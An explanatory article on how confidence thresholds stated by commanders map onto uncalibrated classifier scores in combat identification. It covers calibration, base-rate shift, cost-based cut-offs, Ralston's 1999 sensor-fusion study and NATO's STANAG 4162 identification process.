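# Applying human-set confidence thresholds to uncalibrated classifier scores

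## Scores, thresholds and calibration

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. For each input, most classifiers give every category a score, often between 0 and 1. Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral, reliably enough to act on the decision. The input might be a radar track, and the score for "hostile" might be 0.95. Commanders and officials state their requirements in similar-looking numbers. An order to "engage only at 95 per cent" sets a stated threshold, which is the confidence a decision-maker wants before anyone acts. Somebody then has to pick a cut-off, which is the score at which the system declares an object hostile. The right cut-off may differ from the obvious choice of 0.95, depending on what the order means, how the score behaves and how many of the objects in view are hostile.

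### Four meanings of one order

Suppose a system with a cut-off of 0.95 processes 1,000 tracks, 100 hostile and 900 friendly. The counts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Score | Hostile | Friendly | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more (declared hostile) | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 (declared hostile) | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Below 0.95 (not declared) | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

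The commander may mean that this particular object must have a 95 per cent chance of being hostile. A track with a score of 0.96 falls in the middle band, where 10 of 40 tracks are hostile, so it has a 25 per cent chance of being hostile.

The order may instead refer to precision, the share of objects declared hostile that are actually hostile. Here, precision is 95 out of 140, or 68 per cent.

A third meaning is a false hostile rate of at most 5 per cent. This rate is the share of friendly objects that the system declares hostile. Here it is 45 out of 900, or exactly 5 per cent.

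The order may instead refer to overall accuracy, the share of all tracks that the system classifies correctly. If undeclared tracks count as friendly, the system classifies 95 hostile and 855 friendly tracks correctly, for a total of 950 out of 1,000, or 95 per cent.

A contractor could truthfully report that this system meets a 95 per cent requirement, measured by either the false hostile rate or accuracy, even though nearly a third of the objects it declares hostile are friendly. Accuracy is the weakest safeguard of the four. A system that never declared anything hostile would be 90 per cent accurate on these tracks, and 99 per cent accurate where one object in a hundred was hostile. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about medical classifiers in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They argue that accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally serious,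 and that comparing it across populations with different shares of sick people is generally not meaningful.

Precision and the chance that a single declared object is hostile are more closely related, but they also differ. If every declared object has at least a 95 per cent chance of being hostile, precision will be at least 95 per cent in the long run. But precision can reach 95 per cent even when some declared objects are much less likely to be hostile. For example, if ninety objects each have a 99 per cent chance and ten each have a 60 per cent chance, the average is just over 95 per cent. Someone deciding about one aircraft probably cares about the chance for that aircraft, whereas someone writing a specification may prefer precision or the false hostile rate, because testers can measure them on a range.

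In the War on the Rocks essay *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, Daniel Eichler, a US Air Force pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer, imagine a future soldier whose tablet gives three approaching men a 59 per cent chance of being hostile and offers a strike as one of three options. Eichler and Thompson worry that one soldier will read this as a coin toss and another as a near certainty, and they want soldiers to learn more about probability. But they explain the figure as meaning that 59 times out of 100 the group "will be deemed hostile", which describes how often the software applies the label, not how often the label is correct. Training in probability helps the soldier only if the 59 per cent is the probability that the men are hostile.

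### Why a score need not be a probability

Many neural networks end with softmax, which exponentiates the raw output for each label and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The resulting scores are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do, but softmax doesn't adjust them to match how often the labels are correct. Some other classifiers' scores don't have the form of probabilities. A support vector machine, for example, produces a signed distance from the boundary between two classes (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Classifier Calibration*). Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of an input as independent, usually rank cases correctly but tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1 (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

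Developers often train classifiers to minimise a proper loss, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. This objective does not guarantee that a well-trained model outputs true probabilities, though it is the usual reason for expecting it to. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the guarantee holds for the best of all possible functions, while training searches only a restricted family of them.

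Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. There are two equally common classes and a single measurement x, which is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the first class and from −1 to 3 in the second. The classes overlap completely between −1 and 1, so the true probability of the second class is one half there, 0 to the left and 1 to the right. A smooth curve cannot match these jumps. The best-fitting curve climbs steadily through the overlap, so it gives scores above one half to some cases whose true probability is exactly one half. Logistic regression could also give every case a score of one half, which would match the frequencies perfectly, but training favors the climbing curve because it has a lower loss.

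Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a predictor's scores match frequencies perfectly if and only if no relabelling of those scores (such as turning every 0.7 into 0.6) would lower the loss. A large network has enough capacity to learn such a relabelling itself. The researchers suggest, as a heuristic, that this is why many recent networks have fairly reliable scores after training, while an earlier generation of image classifiers did not. So a score of 0.95 from a modern network may well be close to a probability, but one has to check.

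### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between scores and frequencies. For two classes, Silva Filho and colleagues write the definition as

P(hostile | score = s) = s, for every value of s,

with "hostile" here standing in for their generic positive class. Of the objects scored 0.9, nine in ten are hostile; of those scored 0.2, one in five. A single case can never confirm or refute this.

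Meteorologists were comparing forecast probabilities with outcomes long before machine learning existed. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bands. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49 per cent band, or 53 per cent, so the forecaster slightly underestimated the chance of rain in that band. Only two of the 123 forecasts were for 80 per cent or more. Anyone using a 95 per cent threshold may likewise have the fewest cases in the part of the scale that matters most to them.

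A reliability diagram plots such a table. The horizontal axis shows the average score in each band, or bin, and the vertical axis shows the share of cases in the bin where the event occurred. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because the event occurs less often than the scores imply, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

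Expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between the average score and the observed frequency; then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average score|.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases in five bins and get an average gap of 0.187 between score and observed frequency. The gaps range from 0.05 in the top bin, which holds two cases, to 0.48 in the bin below it, where the average score is 0.77 and the observed frequency is 0.29. The average does not show where on the scale the gaps are large. It also changes with the number of bins, and it is zero for a forecaster who gives every case the same score, the overall frequency.

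When there are more than two labels, researchers in much of the machine-learning literature check only the winning label's score. Silva Filho and colleagues call this weaker property confidence calibration. Suppose 1,000 objects each have a winning label that scores 0.95. The system labels 900 of them friendly and is correct for 882; it labels the other 100 hostile and is correct for 68. It is correct 950 times overall, which matches the score, but only 68 per cent of its "hostile" labels are correct. A threshold for engagement therefore needs calibration for the hostile label specifically.

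A classifier can also be well calibrated on one dataset and poorly calibrated on another. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities over options the user supplies. Its vendor describes it as calibrated. Jev's expected calibration error was 0.007 on requests to a digital assistant, which fits that description, but 0.279 on a hate-speech dataset. On the hate-speech dataset, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 45.5 per cent of the test items, and only 67.4 per cent of those answers were correct. A user who had trusted the vendor's description and set a 90 per cent threshold would have accepted an error rate of about one in three.

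### Calibration and ranking

Discrimination, a classifier's ability to tell hostile objects from friendly ones, is different from calibration. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hostile object receives a higher score than a randomly chosen friendly one.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example of calibration without discrimination. In half of all cases the event has a 90 per cent chance of occurring, and in the other half it has a 10 per cent chance. A classifier that gives every case a score of one half is perfectly calibrated, because the event occurs half the time, but its scores are useless for telling the two kinds of case apart. The paper splits the mean squared error of a score into miscalibration, the information lost between the inputs and the score, and the uncertainty that remains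 even with the full inputs. For the constant score these are 0, 0.16 and 0.09. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) groups the last two as refinement error, which measures how well a classifier separates the classes whether or not it is overconfident.

*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 post from the blog track of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, discusses what calibration means for a single decision. Calibration is a property of the whole group of inputs that share a score, and that group can be a mixture. Suppose nine in ten of the objects scored 0.95 are certainly hostile, and the tenth is of a kind that is friendly half the time, perhaps aircraft coming home along an unusual route. On average, 95 per cent of the objects with that score are hostile, so the score is calibrated. But an object of the second kind has only a 50 per cent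 chance of being hostile, and an operator who knows that a friendly flight is due has good reason to depart from the score. A calibrated score of 0.95 therefore means a 95 per cent chance that the object is hostile given the score and nothing else.

The post concedes that calibration has one practical advantage, since it lets a user set a threshold without labelled cases from the place of use. Its example is an image classifier that is right on 80 per cent of one half of the images and 20 per cent of the other half. An overconfident model predicts 0.9 for the good half and 0.7 for the bad half. These scores rank the two halves correctly, so a cut-off of 0.8 would select the good half and give 80 per cent accuracy. But a user who wanted 80 per cent accuracy and trusted the scores as probabilities would accept every image, since 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.8, and would get 50 per cent. With labelled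 cases, the user could have found the right cut-off from the same scores. Elkan gave similar advice about naive Bayes in 2001, recommending that the cut-off be found empirically when scores rank cases well but are inaccurate as probabilities.

The post's emphasis on ranking usefully corrects papers that present calibration as a safety property in itself. But both properties matter when an order sets a numerical confidence threshold, such as 95 per cent. Discrimination, or how well the scores rank hostile objects above friendly ones, determines how many hostile objects a system can catch for a given number of friends endangered. Calibration determines whether anyone can locate the 95 per cent threshold by reading the score.

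### What a threshold implies about costs

Decision theory ties a threshold to the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be a calibrated probability that an object is hostile, C1 the cost of engaging a friend and C2 the cost of missing an enemy. Declaring the object hostile has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because it does harm only if the object is friendly. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C2. Declaring is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to

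p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If engaging a friend is 19 times as bad as missing an enemy, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8.

The rule can also be used to infer the relative losses that a threshold implies. An official who asks for 95 per cent implicitly treats losing a friend as 19 times as bad as missing an enemy. The ratio is 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent, so the seemingly small step from 95 to 99 multiplies the implied weight on friendly lives by about five. Officials may not intend this, and some probably choose 95 because it is a familiar round figure, but once the threshold governs engagements, it applies that weighting regardless of their intent.

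In Elkan's general version, correct decisions can also have costs. C1 is then how much worse it is to engage a friend than to leave one alone, and C2 is how much worse it is to miss an enemy than to engage one. Elkan warns that people easily measure such costs from inconsistent baselines, for instance by counting a forgone gain as a loss in one case and ignoring it in another. In Elkan's credit-card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on the size of the payment, so no single threshold suits every transaction. Air defence has the same problem, because missing a reconnaissance drone and missing a missile bound for a crowded base are different losses, and a fixed 95 per cent threshold does not account for the difference.

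The rule requires a probability, but the user has only a score. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that someone who sees only a calibrated score does best by using it in the rule as if it were the true probability. Flores and colleagues add that a fixed threshold requires less than full calibration. With a threshold of 0.95, the score only has to be above 0.95 when the true probability is above it and below 0.95 when the true probability is below it, and errors elsewhere on the scale do no harm. This holds only while the costs and the mix of objects stay the same. If either may change, the score has to be accurate over the whole range in which the threshold might fall.

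### When hostile objects become rare

The mix of objects enters through the base rate, the share of all cases that belong to a class. Suppose engineers calibrated a classifier on a test set in which half the objects were hostile, and an object scores 0.95. On that test set the odds that such an object is hostile are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Before anyone looked at the evidence the odds were 1 to 1. The evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 19, and this multiplier is the likelihood ratio: the evidence is 19 times as probable from a hostile object as from a friendly one. (Some military methods set their threshold on the likelihood ratio directly.)

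In a sector where one object in a hundred is hostile, the odds before the evidence are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 99, so the probability that the object is hostile is 19/118, or about 16 per cent. With the same classifier and the same evidence, the display still shows 0.95, but about five out of six such objects are friends.

Counting the objects gives the same answer. The system in the table of 1,000 tracks catches 95 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of friendly ones. Among 10,000 objects of which 100 are hostile, it would label 95 hostile objects and 495 friendly ones as hostile, so its precision would be 16 per cent. Its false hostile rate would still be 5 per cent and its accuracy still 95 per cent.

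The general correction multiplies the odds by the change in the base rate. If p is the probability that was right at base rate b, the probability at a new base rate b′ is

p′ = p × (b′/b) / [ p × (b′/b) + (1 − p) × (1 − b′)/(1 − b) ].

Elkan proved an equivalent formula, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gave what became the standard procedure for applying it. The results below are for a score calibrated at a base rate of one half.

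| Share of objects that are hostile | Chance that an object scored 0.95 is hostile | Score needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.987 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.994 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.997 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.9995 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.99995 |

The last column shows how demanding the order becomes. At a base rate of one in a hundred, the cut-off has to separate 0.9995 from 0.999, and few test sets hold enough cases to show that a classifier is reliable at that resolution. Some products cannot express that difference at all. Jev, for example, returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. Low base rates are a realistic worry in air defence. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries operated beneath some 41,000 friendly sorties.

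Engineers often create the mismatch between training and deployment data deliberately. Flores and colleagues note that developers train many medical scores on more balanced mixtures than the clinic will supply, and developers may be tempted to do the same wherever hostile examples are scarce. The mismatch can also make scores too low instead of too high, when positives are more common in deployment than in training. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on balanced classes and deployed where positives outnumber negatives four to one, for which the usual cut-off of 0.5 should fall to 0.2.

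How much this matters in practice depends on how far the base rate moves. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank that passes a customer's message to a human whenever its model is less than 90 per cent confident. After an outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. They simulated such changes by resampling labelled test sets and found that moderate shifts had little effect. With the threshold fixed in advance, Jev's error rate among the answers it accepted rose from 20.5 to 20.9 per cent on financial news and from 3.1 to 3.9 per cent on question types. The miscalibration already present was the larger problem. However, those figures are averages over 200 random shifts, and a fall in the base rate from one in two to one in a hundred changes the odds by a factor of 99. The finding is a reason to check basic calibration first, but it is weak evidence that a classifier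 would stay reliable when moved from a balanced test range to airspace where nearly all aircraft are friendly.

### Three ways the mapping breaks

A cut-off of 0.95 may not correspond to a stated threshold of 95 per cent if the score was never calibrated, the base rate has moved, or the inputs have changed. The standard repair is a monotone rescaling, which replaces every score with a new number and never reverses the order of two objects. It can help much more in some of these cases than in others.

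If a score was never calibrated, rescaling is the right tool, provided that higher scores do correspond to higher probabilities and that labelled cases from the place of use are available. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the popular logistic curve suits underconfident scores, is likely to make some overconfident ones worse, and will distort scores that were already calibrated. Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, belongs to the same family of rescalings. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) describes discrimination as "the hard part" and calibration as "the fixable part".

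Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any cut-off on a monotonically rescaled score is equivalent to some cut-off on the original score. Rescaling can show which score corresponds to a 95 per cent chance that an object is hostile, if any does, but it offers no new trade-off between endangering friends and missing enemies. In the table of 1,000 tracks, only 85 per cent of those scored 0.99 or more are hostile. Unless a higher cut-off within that band picks out a group that is at least 95 per cent hostile, accurate recalibration would leave no object at 95 per cent, and a system with a 95 per cent threshold should not declare any of them hostile.

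If only the base rate has changed, the correction formula is a monotone rescaling of the scores, and for two classes it corrects for the change exactly. This requires hostile and friendly objects each to look as they did in the test set. It also requires an estimate of the new base rate, which nobody can observe directly. The procedure of Saerens and colleagues estimates it from unlabelled cases by correcting the scores with a trial base rate, averaging the corrected scores to get a better estimate, and repeating until the estimate settles. But any error already in the scores carries through the formula. On the hate-speech data, Iqbal and colleagues found that a version of this procedure lowered Jev's calibration error under shifted base rates only from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating on labelled cases before correcting for the base rate lowered it to 0.071.

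No rescaling can be relied on if the inputs have changed, for example because a sensor has worn, an enemy has adopted new tactics, or a friendly force has brought in an aircraft type that was absent from the classifier's training data. The likelihood ratio behind a given score is then different, and the order of the scores may also be wrong, with some friends ranked above most enemies. Fresh labelled cases from the new conditions would allow a rescaling that made each score accurate on average, though if the change had erased the difference between friend and enemy, the calibrated score for every object would be the base rate. Such labels are usually missing, and the ICLR Blogposts essay describes keeping a model calibrated under changed conditions as an open problem. Even with the labels, a rescaling uses only the score, so if a new friendly type and a real attacker both score 0.97, they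 will also have the same score after rescaling.

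## Computing a threshold from the costs of error: the 1999 IDA study and NATO's identification process

The cost rule needs a probability that the object is hostile, but air defence crews start with indications such as a missing transponder reply, a radar echo that resembles a hostile type, or a report from another unit. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) describes a way to turn such indications into a probability and the costs of error into a cut-off. James Ralston wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that advises the US Department of Defense. The paper's performance figures and costs are all hypothetical, so they don't show how well any real system performs.

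### Four sensors, 54 states

Ralston calls any source of identification a sensor, including a human observer. The example has four sensors: IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a working friendly transponder answers; a system that recognises an aircraft's type without its cooperation, for instance from its radar signature; visual observation; and a data network that carries other units' identifications. For each sensor, a performance matrix gives the probability of each possible indication if the aircraft is friendly and if it is hostile. The likelihood ratio for an indication is its probability for hostile aircraft divided by its probability for friendly aircraft.

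| Sensor | Indication | If friendly | If hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Valid reply | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| IFF | No reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Radar signature | Friend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Radar signature | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Radar signature | Unknown | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| Visual | Friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Visual | Hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
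| Visual | Unknown | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Network | Friend | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Network | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Network | Unknown | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

An "unknown" result can be evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The network identifies most friends as friends, so it is three times as likely to return "unknown" for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one. The visual observer is equally likely to report "unknown" for either, so that report does not change the probability that the aircraft is hostile.

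IFF has two possible indications and each of the other three sensors has three, so the suite has 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combined states. Ralston assumes that the sensors err independently, which makes the probability of a state the product of four entries from the table. In one state, the aircraft gives no IFF reply and the other three sensors all indicate "hostile". A friendly aircraft produces this state with probability 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and a hostile one with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.027. The likelihood ratio is 0.027/0.0001 = 270, the highest of the 54 states.

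### Ranking the states

An identification rule specifies, for each of the 54 states, whether to declare the aircraft hostile. That allows 2^54 different rules, roughly 10^16, which is far too many to test one by one. Ralston instead ranks the states by likelihood ratio and considers only 55 rules. The most cautious rule never declares an aircraft hostile. The next does so only for the top-ranked state, which has a ratio of 270, and each later rule adds the next state in the ranking until the last rule declares every aircraft hostile. No other rule built on the same sensors can catch more hostile aircraft than one of these without also endangering more friendly ones.

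Ralston plots the 55 rules by the share of friends and the share of enemies each declares hostile, and calls the resulting curve the identification system operating characteristic. Radar engineers use a similar curve to trade detections against false alarms. A rule that declares only the first state hostile catches 2.7 per cent of hostile aircraft and endangers 0.01 per cent of friendly ones. Extending the rule to the first eight states catches half of the hostile aircraft and endangers about 1 per cent of friendly ones.

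Ralston then adds three more mediocre sources: compliance with airspace procedures, the aircraft's point of origin, and observed hostile action. With all seven sources, a rule that still catches half of the hostile aircraft endangers only about 0.2 per cent of friendly aircraft. If 99 per cent of the traffic is friendly, precision rises from about 34 to about 72 per cent.

### Five labels and what they cost

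Ralston takes five labels from a system then under development for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system: "hostile", "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown-assume friend" and "friend". Generally, only "hostile" leads directly to engagement. Each label has one cost if the aircraft is friendly and another if it is hostile. In the example, calling a friend "hostile" has the highest cost. Calling it "unknown-assume enemy" has a much lower cost because that label does not necessarily lead to firing.

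The cut-off between two neighbouring labels is the likelihood ratio at which their expected costs are equal. For the top two labels, "hostile" is cheaper when

likelihood ratio > (friendly share ÷ hostile share) × (extra cost of "hostile" if friendly ÷ extra cost of "assume enemy" if hostile).

Ralston assumes that 90 per cent of the traffic is friendly, which makes the first factor 9. The assumed costs make the second factor 9 as well, so the cut-off is 81. The table lists all the cut-offs, the corresponding chance that an aircraft is hostile, and the share of aircraft that receive each label.

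| Label | Lowest likelihood ratio | Lowest chance of being hostile | Share of friends | Share of enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 81 | 90% | 0.06% | 12.8% |
| Unknown-assume enemy | 6.3 | 41% | 4.4% | 64.7% |
| Unknown evaluated | 1.8 | 17% | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Unknown-assume friend | 0.9 | 9% | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Friend | None | None | 88.3% | 8.7% |

These costs therefore imply a threshold of 90 per cent, although no one in the example states one. The threshold also depends on which other labels are available. An enemy labelled "assume enemy" remains under suspicion, so failing to label it "hostile" is a minor error. If "friend" and "hostile" were the only labels, failing to label an enemy "hostile" would mean labelling it "friend", and the same cost assumptions would give a lower threshold.

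Only two of the 54 states have ratios above 81. One is the state worked out above. The other, with a ratio of 202.5, differs only in that the network cannot identify the aircraft. About one hostile aircraft in eight falls into one of these two states. The rule is cautious about firing, but it still labels nearly 9 per cent of enemies "friend". No other rule using these sensors has a lower expected cost, given these error costs, so a commander might reasonably conclude that the sensors are inadequate.

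### One aircraft in two theatres

Suppose a commander replaces Ralston's costs with an order to engage only when an aircraft is at least 95 per cent likely to be hostile. Where 90 per cent of traffic is friendly, the odds before any evidence are 9 to 1 that an aircraft is friendly. Indications with a likelihood ratio of 270 change the odds to 30 to 1 that it is hostile, a probability of about 97 per cent, so the aircraft meets the threshold. Where 99 per cent of traffic is friendly, the same indications give odds of 270 to 99 that it is hostile, or about 73 per cent. This is below the threshold, and if the commander fired on every such aircraft, more than a quarter of those fired on would be friendly.

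Implementing the order requires a likelihood-ratio cut-off of 171 in the first theatre and 1,881 in the second. No combination of readings from the four sensors comes near 1,881. Ralston reaches a similar result with the original error costs. When friendly traffic rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the cut-off for "hostile" rises from 81 to 891, and "hostile" never has the lowest expected cost. The readings that point most strongly to an enemy are labelled only "unknown-assume enemy".

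The two theatres could be the same place a few days apart, since Ralston suggests that 99 per cent friendly traffic might follow several days of a successful campaign against enemy aircraft. A cut-off set correctly at the start of such a campaign would be dangerously low by its end.

With so few states, nearby thresholds can also have the same effect. In the first theatre, a commander who raised the requirement from 90 to 95 per cent to be safer would change nothing, because the same two states meet both thresholds and the third-ranked state gives only an 86 per cent chance. Raising it to 97 per cent would prevent any hostile declarations, because even the best state falls just short of that.

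In a harsher scenario, Ralston makes half the traffic hostile and raises the cost of calling an enemy "friend". The cut-off for "hostile" falls to 9, and eleven states now qualify. In two of them the aircraft has given a valid IFF reply, but the radar signature and the observer both indicate "hostile". Calling these aircraft hostile is sound under the hypothetical matrices, because one hostile aircraft in ten gives a valid reply and the other evidence outweighs that reply. But a crew would have to trust the matrices a great deal to fire on an aircraft that had just identified itself as friendly.

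Ralston also considers commanders who set error limits instead of costs, such as declaring less than 1 per cent of friends hostile and less than 1 per cent of enemies friendly. The system gives no label where the evidence cannot meet these limits, which happens often with mediocre sensors. Ralston calls the limits "confidence criteria", but the 1 per cent limit for friends applies to the false hostile rate, which is the share of friends declared hostile, not the share of hostile declarations that are wrong. With the four sensors, a 1 per cent limit allows the system to declare aircraft in the seven highest-ranked states hostile. If 99 per cent of the traffic were friendly, about two-thirds of those aircraft would be friends.

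### NATO's version of the calculation

NATO's Identification Data Combining Process, set out in NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4162, is built on the same mathematics. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes how the process works and how Airbus Defence and Space extended it. According to Bodenmüller, airborne reconnaissance systems and several naval and ground-based air defence systems already use the process.

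NATO's identification process begins when a sensor's output is matched to a track. The software then determines whether the source has made a declaration, such as "no IFF reply". This is already a yes-or-no decision, sometimes made after averaging several attempts at the match. The software uses the declaration to select a row from a source probability matrix. The row, called a likelihood vector, gives the probability of that declaration for each kind of object the sensor can tell apart.

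Sensors seldom sort objects into the classes a commander cares about. An IFF interrogator, for example, distinguishes aircraft with a working friendly transponder from aircraft without one, but some friendly aircraft lack a working transponder. A second table, the mapping matrix, therefore translates the vector into output classes. A common set has six classes, dividing own, enemy and non-aligned forces each into civil and military.

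Invented figures for IFF show how the two tables fit together. Suppose an aircraft with a working transponder fails to reply 5 per cent of the time, and one without fails to reply 99 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of own military aircraft have a working transponder, the probability of silence from one of them is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.14. If no enemy aircraft has one, the probability of silence from an enemy is 0.99, about seven times as high. If the share of own aircraft with working transponders falls to 60 per cent, the ratio drops to about 2.3, although the interrogator is as good as before. Engineers can measure the equipment described in the first table on a range, but somebody has to keep the second table up to date with who is flying and in what condition.

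Once every source has a vector over the output classes, the process multiplies the vectors together and applies Bayes' theorem, using base rates known in the standard as the force mix ratio, to get a posterior probability for each class. A loss table assigns a loss to every pairing of a class with an identity label, and the software recommends the label with the lowest expected loss. Krüger and Hirschhäuser (2009), in *Source Conflicts in Bayesian Identification*, list the standard labels as Friend, Assumed Friend, Neutral, Suspect, Hostile and Unknown. When the expected losses are too close to decide between labels, Bodenmüller advises falling back on written rules.

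The right loss table depends on the situation. Bodenmüller's examples are a change of alert state from peace to tension and an aircraft that enters a ship's self-defence zone. Suppose an aircraft has a 73 per cent chance of being hostile. If the table makes engaging a friend nine times as bad as missing an enemy, the threshold for Hostile is 90 per cent and the aircraft should be labelled Suspect. If a self-defence table makes it only twice as bad, the threshold falls to 67 per cent and the aircraft should be labelled Hostile, even though there is no new evidence about who is flying it.

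The process also alerts the operator to contradictions, either when one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely, or when the combined evidence points strongly to a class that is rare according to the force mix ratio. The aircraft with the ratio of 270 in nearly all-friendly traffic is an example of the second kind, and an alert would prompt the operator to look again before acting on either number. Conflict is hard to define. Krüger and Hirschhäuser found that two established definitions each had a counterintuitive effect, and tested alternatives against experts' judgments of when sources disagree.

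### The German control-centre prototype

In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000), Christoph Stroscher and Frank Schneider report on a prototype that followed a draft of the standard. They worked at IABG, a German engineering company that had helped to develop it. They installed the prototype in a German Control and Reporting Centre, a ground station that monitors and controls airspace, and ran it on simulated and live data to identify aircraft.

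They judged the process feasible and wrote that imprecise prior data did not cause serious trouble as long as the sensors were known and contributed at least something to identification. Their paper gives no error rates or test counts, so a reader cannot tell how imprecise the data were or how often the recommended identity was correct.

Their practical warnings are more informative. Live data did not behave as the specifications suggested, and the settings could be tuned only in intensive test periods. The software around the standard, such as the part that matches sensor outputs to tracks, could affect performance as much as the fusion itself. They also concluded that the system gives reasonable results only if its designers manage to build operational experience into it.

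Those warnings are hard to reconcile with their claim that the posterior probabilities express the achievable reliability exactly because the process is mathematically consistent. Consistency guarantees only that the output follows from the matrices and the base rates. If live sensors don't perform to their specifications, the output will differ from the true frequencies. The posterior is still a score, and somebody has to check its calibration against aircraft of known identity.

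Bodenmüller offers little more on this point. The 2018 paper reports that the identifications met operators' expectations, but that military restrictions prevent the publication of significant results. Operators may well be good judges, but comparing the software's identifications with their expectations would not reveal errors that both made.

### A neural network as one of the sources

One of the Airbus extensions adds a learned classifier. The company's naval and ground systems use daylight and infrared cameras with automatic target recognition, which combines an artificial neural network with model-based recognition. It outputs a probability for each platform type, such as fighter or helicopter. Bodenmüller explains that because this output already has the form of a probability distribution, the system can treat it as a likelihood vector and fuse it directly.

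A likelihood vector should give the probability of the evidence given each class, but a classifier normally estimates the probability of each class given the evidence, which depends partly on the mix of classes in its training data. When the fusion process then applies the local mix of platforms, it counts base rates twice, unless the training classes were equally common or someone has divided each class's score by its share of the training data. Bodenmüller does not describe such a correction.

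The other difficulty is overconfidence, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives an overconfident source too much influence. Suppose a neural network replaced the radar-signature sensor in Ralston's suite and gave an aircraft a score of 0.99 for "hostile" and 0.01 for "friendly". Used directly as likelihoods, these scores give a ratio of 99. But if only six in seven aircraft with that score were hostile in a test with equal numbers of both, the true ratio would be 6. If the other three sensors gave the same indications as before, they would contribute a combined ratio of 45. With 99 per cent friendly traffic, the system would then compute a 98 per cent chance that the aircraft was hostile, when the correct figure was 73 per cent.

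Ground-surveillance radars present a similar problem, because some attach a probability to their classification of a moving target. The Airbus system assigns that probability to the reported class and divides the rest equally among the others. This ignores any knowledge of which classes the radar tends to confuse. Bodenmüller recommends agreeing with the vendor on what the reported classifications and probabilities mean, which is sensible for any score that enters the process.

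### What a label leaves behind

Ships, aircraft and ground units share tracks over radio networks such as Link 16 and Link 22. Bodenmüller notes that these networks pass on only the final identification. The receiving unit learns that an aircraft is "hostile", but not which sensors contributed, how strong the evidence was, or what force mix and losses the sender assumed.

Ralston's example shows how much the meaning of "hostile" can vary. Under the original costs and 90 per cent friendly traffic, two states are labelled "hostile", and their joint likelihood ratio is about 214. Under the harsher scenario, eleven states get that label, and their joint ratio is about 35. Suppose a receiving unit has no evidence of its own and operates where 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly. The label then means a 96 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile if the sender's rule came from the first scenario,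 but 79 per cent if it came from the second. A receiver whose commander has ordered 95 per cent could act on the first label but not the second, and it cannot tell them apart because they are identical over the link.

Weaker evidence is lost as well. If 90 per cent of traffic is friendly and two units each hold independent evidence with a ratio of 50, either ratio alone gives an 85 per cent chance of hostility, so both units report "unknown-assume enemy". Their combined evidence has a ratio of 2,500, which raises the chance above 99 per cent. A receiver cannot work this out from the two reports unless it knows the evidence behind each one.

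The NATO process would therefore have units exchange uninterpreted likelihood vectors, so that each receiver can apply its own force mix and losses. This need not add much traffic. Stroscher and Schneider point out that every source output corresponds to a predefined vector, so a unit can send a reference to the vector instead of the numbers. All units must then hold the same set of vectors, and if one navy corrected a matrix and another did not, this would create a new kind of mismatch.

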